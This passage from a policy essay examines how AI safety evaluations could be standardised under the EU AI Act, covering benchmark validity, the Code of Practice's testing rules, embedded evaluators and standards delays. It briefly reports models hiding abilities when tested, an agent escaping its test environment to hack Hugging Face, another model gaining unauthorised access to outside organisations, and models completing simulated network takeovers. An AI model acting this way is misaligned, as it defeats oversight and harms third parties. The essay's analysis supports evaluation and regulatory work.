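Some of these benefits don't require a fixed test. If every report stated the testers' access, time and funding, readers could see which developer had tried harder, even if the tests differed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts the information companies could share with outside evaluators into three levels, from bare assertions about internal tests to full reports and red-teaming transcripts. A report could state in one line which level its evaluators received. Shared software would also help small evaluators whether or not the law required them to use it.

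Comparing the models themselves requires running the same test on each. Legal certainty requires a fixed method and pass condition, and a joint pause requires a trigger that all the companies recognise.

A minimum for weak developers falls somewhere between. A regulator can easily enforce a duty to report, but a company could comply by reporting that it had done almost nothing. Under the scoring Staufer and colleagues used, a report gets full marks for the item on review if it admits that nobody reviewed the work and justifies the omission. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a newer system for organising evaluation results, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test. Raising the minimum takes a rule about the testing itself, though the rule could require an uplift trial or an outside tester without specifying every step.

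### Whether a low minimum becomes the norm

The main objection is that a standard would weaken testing at the best developers. Committees that work by consensus tend to settle on requirements most members can already meet. Once a company can get legal protection by meeting those requirements, it has less reason to pay for more demanding tests. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cut their elicitation to the required minimum, the loss could outweigh any improvement at other companies, because these three make some of the most capable models.

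The committee's membership makes this worse. Kilian and colleagues describe an imbalance of influence in standards committees, where small firms often lack the resources to take part. According to CEN-CENELEC, consumers are represented too, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But the minutes are not public, so outsiders can't easily find out who argued for a lower requirement.

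Supporters of standards can reply that a minimum doesn't forbid anyone from doing more, and that developers would still have some reasons to test thoroughly, such as wanting to know what their own models can do. They can also cite the abandoned pledges as evidence that voluntary practice may decline even without a standard. These arguments are convincing for companies that now report no elicitation, but speculative for the leading three, because nobody has yet seen how they behave under such a standard.

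The drafters could try to prevent the problem by requiring the state of the art, as the Code does, so that the minimum rises whenever best practice improves. But that wording is vague again, which is what made the duty hard to enforce. A precise minimum is easier to enforce, but someone has to keep raising it. The taskforce would aim to raise it every year, whereas EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years to get from the Commission's first request to the Official Journal.

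## The case for keeping evaluations as research

Even a taskforce that revised its standards every year would need to know what to write in them. Critics of standardisation think nobody knows this yet for much of AI testing. They worry that a standard written too early would give legal weight to whatever tests happened to exist.

### What standards rest on in other fields

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, starts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard. A standard is an agreed way to carry out a technical process. Experts in the subject develop it, and a recognised professional body usually approves it. Most standards are voluntary, so they have influence only if the people affected accept them. Standards bodies earn that acceptance largely through procedure. The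 International Organization for Standardization, for example, has strict voting rules, a policy of balancing the interests represented and a process for dealing with objections.

In other technical fields, people first agree on a standard and then test products against it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI has reversed this order. A company or research group publishes a benchmark, developers report their scores, and policymakers come to treat the scores as if a standards body had approved the test. Abdu and Jacobs call this confusion the "standards metaphor". Nobody represented the public when the benchmark was designed, and its designers may have a stake in the results. There is also little agreement about which benchmark suits which purpose, so a developer can choose the ones on which its model scores well.

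They have a similar complaint about expertise. A standard on child safety would normally involve people who work in child protection. When OpenAI cites its own work on child safety, bias and elections as evidence that it leads in safety, AI specialists are in effect deciding what safety means in those fields.

Abdu and Jacobs say that making evaluations more like standards would not solve these problems, because it would add to the tests' unearned authority. But they want real standards for AI, with public deliberation first and tests afterwards. Their argument supports waiting to turn existing tests into law, but it does not support a developer that would prefer no rules at all. They also acknowledge that industry has often dominated standards committees in other fields, so AI differs from those fields partly in degree.

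### What a score measures

Good procedure can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the concept it is meant to measure, such as bias or respect for privacy. Before putting a pass mark into law, drafters need to know what the test measures, how large its error is and how scores relate to harm.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

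Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in roughly the same order. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed, but the rankings from benchmarks of bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content were often unrelated and sometimes ran in opposite directions.

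One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ has correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so someone drafting a standard based on common practice might well choose it.

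Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may name several properties that don't correlate. If so, a drafter who set one pass mark for bias would be choosing among those properties, perhaps without realising it.

The size of the error is a separate problem. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that measure whether models comply with harmful requests. Each benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is another AI model with instructions for marking the responses. They collected responses from 13 open models and had all five scorers mark the same responses. The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

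| Scorer taken from | Responses judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer checks for specific harmful detail. Excluding the extreme case at the top, the results range from 12% to 45%. A confidence interval like the one in the Hong trial accounts for chance but would not reveal this kind of difference between scorers. The choice of scorer also changed the models' ranking. The safest and least safe models stayed near the ends, but one model trained for finance moved by nine places. A pass mark matters most for models in the middle, where the rankings were least stable.

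*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks fail to estimate the probability of real-world hazards. Careful trials have this problem too. A margin of ten percentage points in an uplift trial limits how many more novices complete some laboratory tasks. To justify that margin as a safety limit, someone would have to estimate how much an increase of that size changes the chance of an attack.

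These findings don't apply equally to every evaluation. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots' answers to questions, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not study tests of cyber or biological capabilities. A cyber test in a simulated network shows fairly clearly whether the model took control, although someone still has to judge what that implies for a real company. The chatbot benchmarks also agreed more on concrete harms. Agreement between their rankings was 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Researchers may therefore be much closer to a standard test for helping with fraud than to one for violating privacy.

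### Why "robust" does not specify a test

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, which roughly means they keep working well when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can test for this without first deciding what has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what").

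Which aspect of a system's performance has to stay stable depends on which errors matter. A filter that selects videos for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some acceptable videos. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alarms. If both systems became slightly less accurate in bad conditions, how serious that was would depend on which kind of error had increased.

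To show how much the relevant changes can vary, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical imaging. Both used the same general type of neural network to detect disease, and both measured how well it distinguished positive from negative cases before and after a disturbance. But the disturbances had almost nothing in common:

- In the kidney cancer study, the system examined images of tissue samples. The researchers tested whether someone could fool it by subtly altering the images, using six methods of attack at three strengths each.
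- In the tuberculosis study, the system examined chest X-rays. The researchers had trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested whether it still worked on images from the United States.

A system could pass either test and fail the other. If a standard required only the attacks, the maker of the X-ray system could comply without learning that the system failed on patients from another country. If it required every known test, many makers would pay for tests that had little to do with their product. If it required "appropriate" tests, the makers would decide which tests those were.

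Tamponi and colleagues still propose standards for robustness. General standards would set out shared principles, more detailed ones would cover each field, and a repository of recommended methods could change more quickly. The field-specific standards would list the disturbances to consider and link them to tests. This seems workable for chest X-rays, because the intended use narrows the list. It is harder to see how it would work for a general-purpose model, which people may use to read X-rays, write software or plan a holiday.

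### Who fills in a vague rule

A committee with a deadline but no settled method can still publish a standard by leaving the difficult parts open. Cofone (2026), in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that the regulated company then fills in those parts. Suppose a law requires a fraud-detection system to be accurate, but no standard specifies an acceptable rate of false accusations. The company or agency running the system picks a rate and documents its reasons. If the system later accuses innocent people, a court may have only that document to judge the system against.

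Cofone illustrates the harm with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so nothing outside the agency forced it to correct the system early.

In US employment law, regulators once filled such a gap. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that create unjustified disparities between groups, but it doesn't say how to measure a disparity. Federal guidelines from 1978 supplied a method, including how to compare pass rates and what difference counts as a problem. But regulators wrote them for paper-and-pencil tests, and nobody has produced an equivalent for AI hiring tools. According to Cofone, companies' internal documents are starting to fill that gap in practice.

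One of the best arguments against early standards is that they could let companies go on judging themselves much as before, while making the results harder for an authority to challenge. The Joint Research Centre expects that some harmonised standards will have to tell companies to choose suitable measures. A company could then follow its own choice and still gain the presumption of conformity.

### Too early, or impossible

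Some people who say AI isn't ready for standard tests mean that the science is too young, which time and research could fix. Others mean that AI systems vary and change too much for any fixed test, so waiting would not help.

One argument for keeping evaluations as research is that the science is immature. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument when he told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and asked for money for research on measurement. Similarly, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes good standardised assessments as difficult to develop, and its goals for future research include protocols that different organisations could share. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, agree that evaluation is immature but still want standards now.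 They propose that laboratories report how much results vary between runs and that the standard define how much variation is acceptable.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) are more pessimistic in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that fixed rules suit a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI systems differ in their design, data and uses, and often change quickly, so Coglianese and Crum consider even uniform performance tests unrealistic for AI as a whole. They make an exception for narrow uses such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which could take the same test as any other brakes. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) applies the argument to general-purpose models and adds that performance standards for them would be hard to monitor and enforce.

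General-purpose models have so many uses that there is good reason to doubt one test could certify them as safe. This objection is weaker against a dangerous-capability evaluation, which concerns one kind of harm. A model's ability to break into a company's network, for example, doesn't depend on what else people use it for.

*NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) falls between these positions. NIST began setting federal computing standards in the 1960s and succeeded with narrow subjects such as data formats and encryption. It also ran successful certification programmes for encryption and for compilers, the programs that translate code into a form computers can run. It had much less success with general software quality. When it tried to standardise software testing, it could list types of test but could recommend little more than that each vendor write its own test plan. Choi attributes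 this to a gap in the science of software engineering. An earlier paper, *Institutional Choice for Software Safety Standards* (Choi, 2022), argued that putting more experts into a central agency was unlikely to close that gap. On this account the gap could in principle be closed, but half a century of work has not done so. The record also suggests starting with narrow tests.

### Who judges developers in the meantime

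The main objection to waiting is that developers judge themselves in the meantime. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that if a law requires evaluation without defining valid evidence, developers keep considerable freedom to choose the prompts, scorer and threshold. In their data, a developer could have reported either 12% or 45% for the same responses, and both figures would have come from published benchmarks. Outside researchers can't easily correct this, because developers hold most of the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes. Developers also have an interest in delay. Abdu and Jacobs read Amodei's testimony as a case for postponing regulation while keeping technical experts, many of whom work for AI companies, at the centre of it.

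One reply is that an early standard would leave developers judging themselves anyway, as Cofone's examples suggest. This is convincing where the standard would have to be vague, but not where it could be a precise rule, such as the non-inferiority test for uplift. The margin in that test might be wrong, but the developer would not get to choose it.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell's more practical reply is to set minimum rules for evidence without requiring everyone to use one benchmark. Standards bodies could require developers to use calibrated scorers, track versions, and claim no more than the test supports. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also want developers to specify their methods in advance and show whether the result changes under another reasonable scorer. These rules would partly pass Cofone's test for a useful rule, which is whether a regulator can check compliance against something other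 than the company's own choices. An official could see that a developer had switched scorers after getting a bad result, but would still have no common score for comparing two companies.

Coglianese and Crum would instead make risk management compulsory, with people overseeing the system throughout its development and use. Since they don't expect a uniform test to become possible, they need a permanent alternative. Those who think standards are only premature need to say what conditions would justify adopting them. They could require, for example, that different scorers judge the same responses similarly and that rival tests of the same harm rank models in a similar order. Researchers could check both conditions for one type of harm at a time, so a regulator could standardise a test for fraud without waiting for privacy tests to meet them.

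## The case for fixing duties and leaving methods open

A regulator can require competent people to test a model even if rival scorers disagree. The law can specify who does the testing, what access, skill and time they must have, and what they must report, while leaving the test's design to them. Under such a rule, a developer can't comply by doing almost nothing, and no committee has to guess years ahead which tasks will reveal danger.

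The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to this. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts who led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, put the detailed rules on testing in Appendix 3. The rules cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer that signs the Code has to follow these rules in the full risk assessment it carries out before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, it can run lighter, automated tests that don't have to meet Appendix 3. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

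### What the testing has to achieve

Appendix 3 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three of the four qualities that some proponents want from standards. The Code's glossary suggests ways to show each one. For internal validity, a developer might use a large enough sample, measure statistical power or rerun the test with stronger prompts. For external validity, it might document how the test differs from the real world. None of these suggestions specifies a number. If a developer ran an uplift trial with 40 people per group, an official could object that its statistical power was too low, but would have to argue why.

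Reproducibility applies to each test separately, so two red teams can attack a model in quite different ways and both comply, as long as someone else could repeat what each did. This avoids much of the conflict between repeatability and adversarial effort, but it leaves regulators without a common score for comparing two companies' models.

The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, including of abilities that a model hides because it detects that it is being tested. Its examples of techniques include more computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and further training. The AI Office could cite this list if a developer never tries further training, although the developer could answer that the examples are not requirements.

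The Code also sets two minimums for elicitation. Testers have to match both the tools the model will probably have in real products and the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse it. How demanding the second minimum is depends on the misuse scenario, since matching a state's hackers takes far more skill and money than matching a lone amateur. The developer writes that scenario, and the Code requires only that it be "appropriate". The Code is more exact about outsiders who might break into a developer's own systems. Its glossary describes them as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Appendix 3 contains no similar description of the people who might misuse a model.

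Developers also have to test their safeguards. If a developer judges a risk acceptable only because the model refuses certain requests, it must check whether those refusals survive an attack, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around them) or further training. The more that judgment depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it.

### Who tests, and with what

Testing teams need technical skill and knowledge of the particular danger. The Code accepts several signs of this expertise, including a PhD, three years of relevant work, and experience designing a widely used evaluation. These are only indications, so an experienced hacker without a degree could qualify.

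The team must have "adequate" access, which includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Otherwise, when the model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is declining to show it. Where appropriate, access also includes the model's written reasoning and its internals, such as activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt).

The Code gives at least 20 business days only as an example of an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. Some outside testers have had less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the laboratory sessions alone in the Hong trial took eight weeks. A developer that treated 20 business days as the normal limit would give most cyber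 testers enough time but would make a study like the Hong trial impossible.

Both the developer and outside evaluators must test the model, with the same standard of access, information and time. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

One of the two exemptions from outside evaluation applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator, despite starting early and, for example, keeping a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then go ahead, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption stops a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. But because the Code doesn't specify how much extra uncertainty to allow for, a developer might gain from offering terms that few good evaluators would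 accept.

### A duty that moves with the field

The drafters rely mainly on the phrase "state of the art" to keep the rules current. The glossary defines *best practice* as whatever developers of the most capable models accept as working best at the time. The *state of the art* is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice.

Suppose none of the large developers gives a model further training before testing whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Leaving out that step could then count as best practice. If a university group shows that further training reveals attacks everyone else has missed, the state of the art changes, and the developers' duty changes with it without any amendment to the Code. A harmonised standard listing the old techniques would stay in force until a committee replaced it.

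Someone still has to decide where the forefront is. One company may keep the best elicitation methods secret, in which case its rivals can hardly be faulted for not using them. A striking new paper may be wrong. The Code also allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and developers and officials could disagree about whether it can.

Developers must record why they chose a particular method and show that record to the AI Office on request. This gives officials a starting point, but it also resembles the situation Cofone warns about, in which a company is judged mainly against its own explanation. Unlike in that situation, an official who knows the published research can compare the explanation with it.

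### The exemption for similar models

A developer can also do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls a *safe reference model*. The developer has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
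- It knows of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

The exemption spares developers a month of outside testing for every small update, which few people would want. US regulators similarly clear many medical devices because they resemble one already on sale. But the exemption brings a fixed test back into rules that otherwise avoid one. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and the developer has to leave a safety margin for measurement error, so an old benchmark that every model passes would not qualify. But a new model could match its predecessor on short questions and be much better at a long task, such as moving through a company's network. The third condition would catch this only if the developer already knew about it, and one reason to hire outside evaluators is to find what the developer doesn't know.

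The reference model may not have had much testing either. A model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without going through the Code's assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This weakness matters less each year because new leading models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so they should fail the benchmark condition.

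A series of small steps could be more troublesome. Developers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If each exempt model could serve as the reference for the next, these gains might add up to a large one that no outsider had examined. The Code seems to prevent this, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and another clause treats the parts an exempt model skipped as still to be done. But the wording could be plainer, and a developer might argue for a looser reading.

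If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a danger in it, the developer has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped. The clause does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

### What the drafters removed

Earlier drafts of the Code were more specific. The second included key performance indicators, which measure whether a company has met a commitment. In March 2025, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) left these out of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, tightened the reporting duties instead, and told readers not to expect any indicators in the final version. Under their stated principles, measures should be specific enough for developers to know how to comply, but the Code should also be easy to update and avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, which companies can satisfy without becoming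 safer.

Some companies were also pressing for less detail, as two unsigned industry submissions in the German parliament's lobbying register show. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objects to a rule that would have made developers commit a set percentage of engineering hours, arguing that it could lock in current approaches and discourage work on automated red teaming. That is a good argument for leaving methods open. But the same submission also opposes giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, which has little to do with method. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asks for outside evaluation to be optional because the science is young and there are few qualified assessors.

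| Subject | What the submissions wanted | What the final Code contains |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering resources | No set percentage of hours | "Adequate" staffing and engineering budgets |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Compulsory, with two exemptions |
| Outside evaluators' access | Flexible, with less emphasis on the model's internals | "Adequate", with internals where appropriate |
| Qualifications of internal teams | No prescribed credentials | Credentials listed as indications |
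| Harmful manipulation | Not on the main list of risks | On the main list |

The final Code imposes more duties than the companies wanted, though it specifies fewer numbers than they had feared. Supporters of open methods would choose roughly this division, although the word "adequate" could turn out to mean very little.

The submission on the third draft would have encouraged outside evaluation before release only if the new model posed additional risks, the developer lacked expertise, and the developer could find qualified assessors. The final exemptions reflect the conditions about risk and assessors but leave out the one about expertise. That omission was important because the largest developers could nearly always say they had enough expertise.

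### Whether open duties turn back into lists

Open wording creates demand for detail, because a developer's lawyers want to know what "adequate" access means and officials have to treat companies consistently. The pressures that produce standards therefore also apply to a rule designed to work without standards.

*Expanding External Access* provides an early example by matching three levels of evaluator access to terms in the Code. The lowest level only lets evaluators send prompts to the model and read its responses. The study equates this with best practice and suggests it for minor updates or low-risk models. The middle level gives evaluators limited access to the model's internals. The study treats this as the state of the art and recommends it after a large jump in capability. The highest level gives them full access, including the ability to train the model further, which the study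 says goes beyond the state of the art.

These levels would make negotiations between developers and evaluators easier, and the study acknowledges that they may change. But the lowest level fits the Code poorly. The study bases its levels on the glossary's definition of "appropriate", whereas Appendix 3 requires access to be "adequate" for evaluations that meet the appendix's own rules. Those rules call for state-of-the-art elicitation and list further training as an example. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts can't train the model. If the levels became the accepted meaning of the Code, some developers could give less access than its text seems to require.

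The European Commission published a more official example in October 2026. Its report on the Code's rules about responsibility for risk examines their wording, context and purpose, and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the rule that most needed clarification and turns it into a detailed checklist. The checklist covers how a company organises itself, so it doesn't limit how anyone tests a model, but it shows that a deliberately general duty can gain a detailed list of requirements in little more than a year.

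The AI Office is also working out how to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026), experts from 19 organisations discussed the Office's proposal in July. Some raised concerns, and the Office says its views may change as the field develops. A score would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly but weak evaluator. It could also exclude unusual testers who find things others miss, as the industry submission on the third draft predicted.

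Most of this detail concerns people, access and organisation, which the position sets out to fix anyway. A checklist of who is responsible for risk, or a minimum level of access, can strengthen an open duty. The trouble would start if the lists also prescribed the test itself, and two developments suggest they might. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that the Commission was planning secondary legislation on how to conduct model evaluations. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) presented guidance from a group of government institutes that includes advice on eliciting a model's abilities. Neither necessarily fixes a test, and the guidance could raise standards at companies that now do little. But a developer's lawyer will find it easier to defend following published guidance than using a new technique, even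 though the Code's definition of the state of the art favours the new technique.

The drafters may not have expected the method to stay open permanently. Oliver and colleagues described the Code as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard exists. According to the final text, developers may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions.

### Officials who can judge an open duty

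To enforce a duty that leaves methods open, officials have to judge whether a developer's elicitation was good, not just check records. That takes people about as skilled as the developer's own.

The Code's chairs knew this. In a statement reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They said that urgent deadlines left nobody with the job of following developments at the frontier. This matters because the legal duty depends on where the frontier is. The chairs asked for a dedicated foresight unit, continuous guidance, and regular reviews of the Code, such as every two years.

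Besides evaluating models itself, the AI Office can now demand documents and request corrective measures. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Office could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Developers of the most capable models received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

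The Office's first hard case concerned two incidents from the summer. An autonomous OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

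The Commission's questions to the two companies covered effects on the EU as well as the number of incidents and the companies' response. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), some questions came from members of the Act's scientific panel, independent experts who took up their posts in June. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A checklist from 2025 might well have left that out. The Code partly supports such questions, because a serious incident or near miss can oblige a developer to reassess its safety framework before the yearly review.

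The case also suggests a limit to the duty. Constantin reports that lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the law. Companies that sign the Code accept that they should assess risks during development too, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could require a company to test the models it sells well but have little power over what happens during the tests, even if a model escapes and attacks someone.

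So far the Office has mostly asked questions. No published decision has found that a developer's elicitation fell short of the state of the art, so it is hard to know how the Office would prove such a case or whether a court would agree.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to documents and models won't be enough. Developers also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling companies how to make them. An official could then see that a company had chosen to stop testing after 20 days, but would still need to know enough about the test to judge whether that was too soon.

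### Evaluators inside the companies

Some people want to go further and place evaluators inside the companies. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed EU safety teams inside leading laboratories. The AI Office has sought expert advice on "embedded evaluations" through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training.

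A resident evaluator could see much that a visitor with 20 business days would miss, such as a test the company dropped after a bad result or a new ability that appeared halfway through training. The evaluator could also change the next test the same week. The law would not need to specify any method for this to work. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and they may hesitate to publish something that could make them lose their access.

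AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to deal with this. It followed calls by several company heads, including Amodei, for outside organisations to work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisations, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. They also want evaluators to examine incidents and the company's training and safeguards as well as its models.

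The letter also asks each company to work with several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. A regulator with its own experts can use such disagreement to judge how uncertain the result is. But if one team believes a model could take over a company's network and another doesn't, officials still have to decide whether to act, without a pass mark to settle the question.

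## Adaptivity: whether rules can keep pace with models

An evaluator inside a company could replace a weak test in a week. The European standards bodies took about 41 months to get their first AI Act standard from the Commission's request to the Official Journal. How much that gap matters depends on how fast safety tests go out of date and what goes wrong when people keep using old ones.

### Why the European standards are late

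The Commission made its request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 it moved the deadline to August, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and they missed that too. The second deadline was never realistic, since Kroet had reported in April, in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, that the standards bodies expected to finish in 2026.

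When JTC 21 met in Copenhagen that November, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, although around 200 people from 22 European countries had registered. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the committee's workload. The drafters of the risk-management standard were going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. After reviewing the cybersecurity draft, the Commission wanted so many improvements that the drafters were rewriting it. The group working on datasets needed more contributors.

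In late 2024, a year and a half after issuing its request, the Commission was also still drafting an amendment to it to clear up difficulties such as the definition of a risk, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the EU has asked for standards on some subjects where no state of the art exists. This would be harder to fix, because more experts could work through 400 comments faster but couldn't write down a settled method that doesn't exist yet. Smith also points out that European standards often run late for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the revision of one cement standard has gone on for over a decade.

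### Speed against consensus

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If the national bodies responded well at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They would leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

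Some committee members warned that a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps would weaken consensus and could seriously harm standardisation, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS. Supporters answered that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. But if the drafters can put off every comment until the next edition, companies may rely on a flawed text in the meantime, even after a consumer group has found a serious gap. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had already taken the issue of openness to the European Ombudsman, as the European Commission's reply to the inquiry explains.

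Even before this, the committee had been putting speed ahead of content that safety tests need. According to ETUC, the risk-management group had set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks to finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026.

For EN 18286, the quality-management standard, about 29 of the 41 months passed before the draft went out for public enquiry. The enquiry, approval, publication and citation took the other 12. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and CEN-CENELEC list a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June, so this standard seems to have taken the normal route. Skipping the vote and putting off the comments could have saved at most about five months. Faster drafting could save more, but a small group is also most likely to overlook something during drafting.

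The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems and gave the missing standards as one reason. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making those dates depend on whether standards and other support tools were available. The amending law instead set fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028.

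### How quickly models beat the UK's test networks

The UK AI Security Institute can change a test without a vote. It has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, first by questioning chatbots and then with *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which a model exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, by one of the institute's researchers, explains how the limits of these tasks led the team to build simulated networks, since a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines.

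One of these networks, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports. The model did not finish a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems.

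That result was surpassed about a month later, in May, when the institute tested a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

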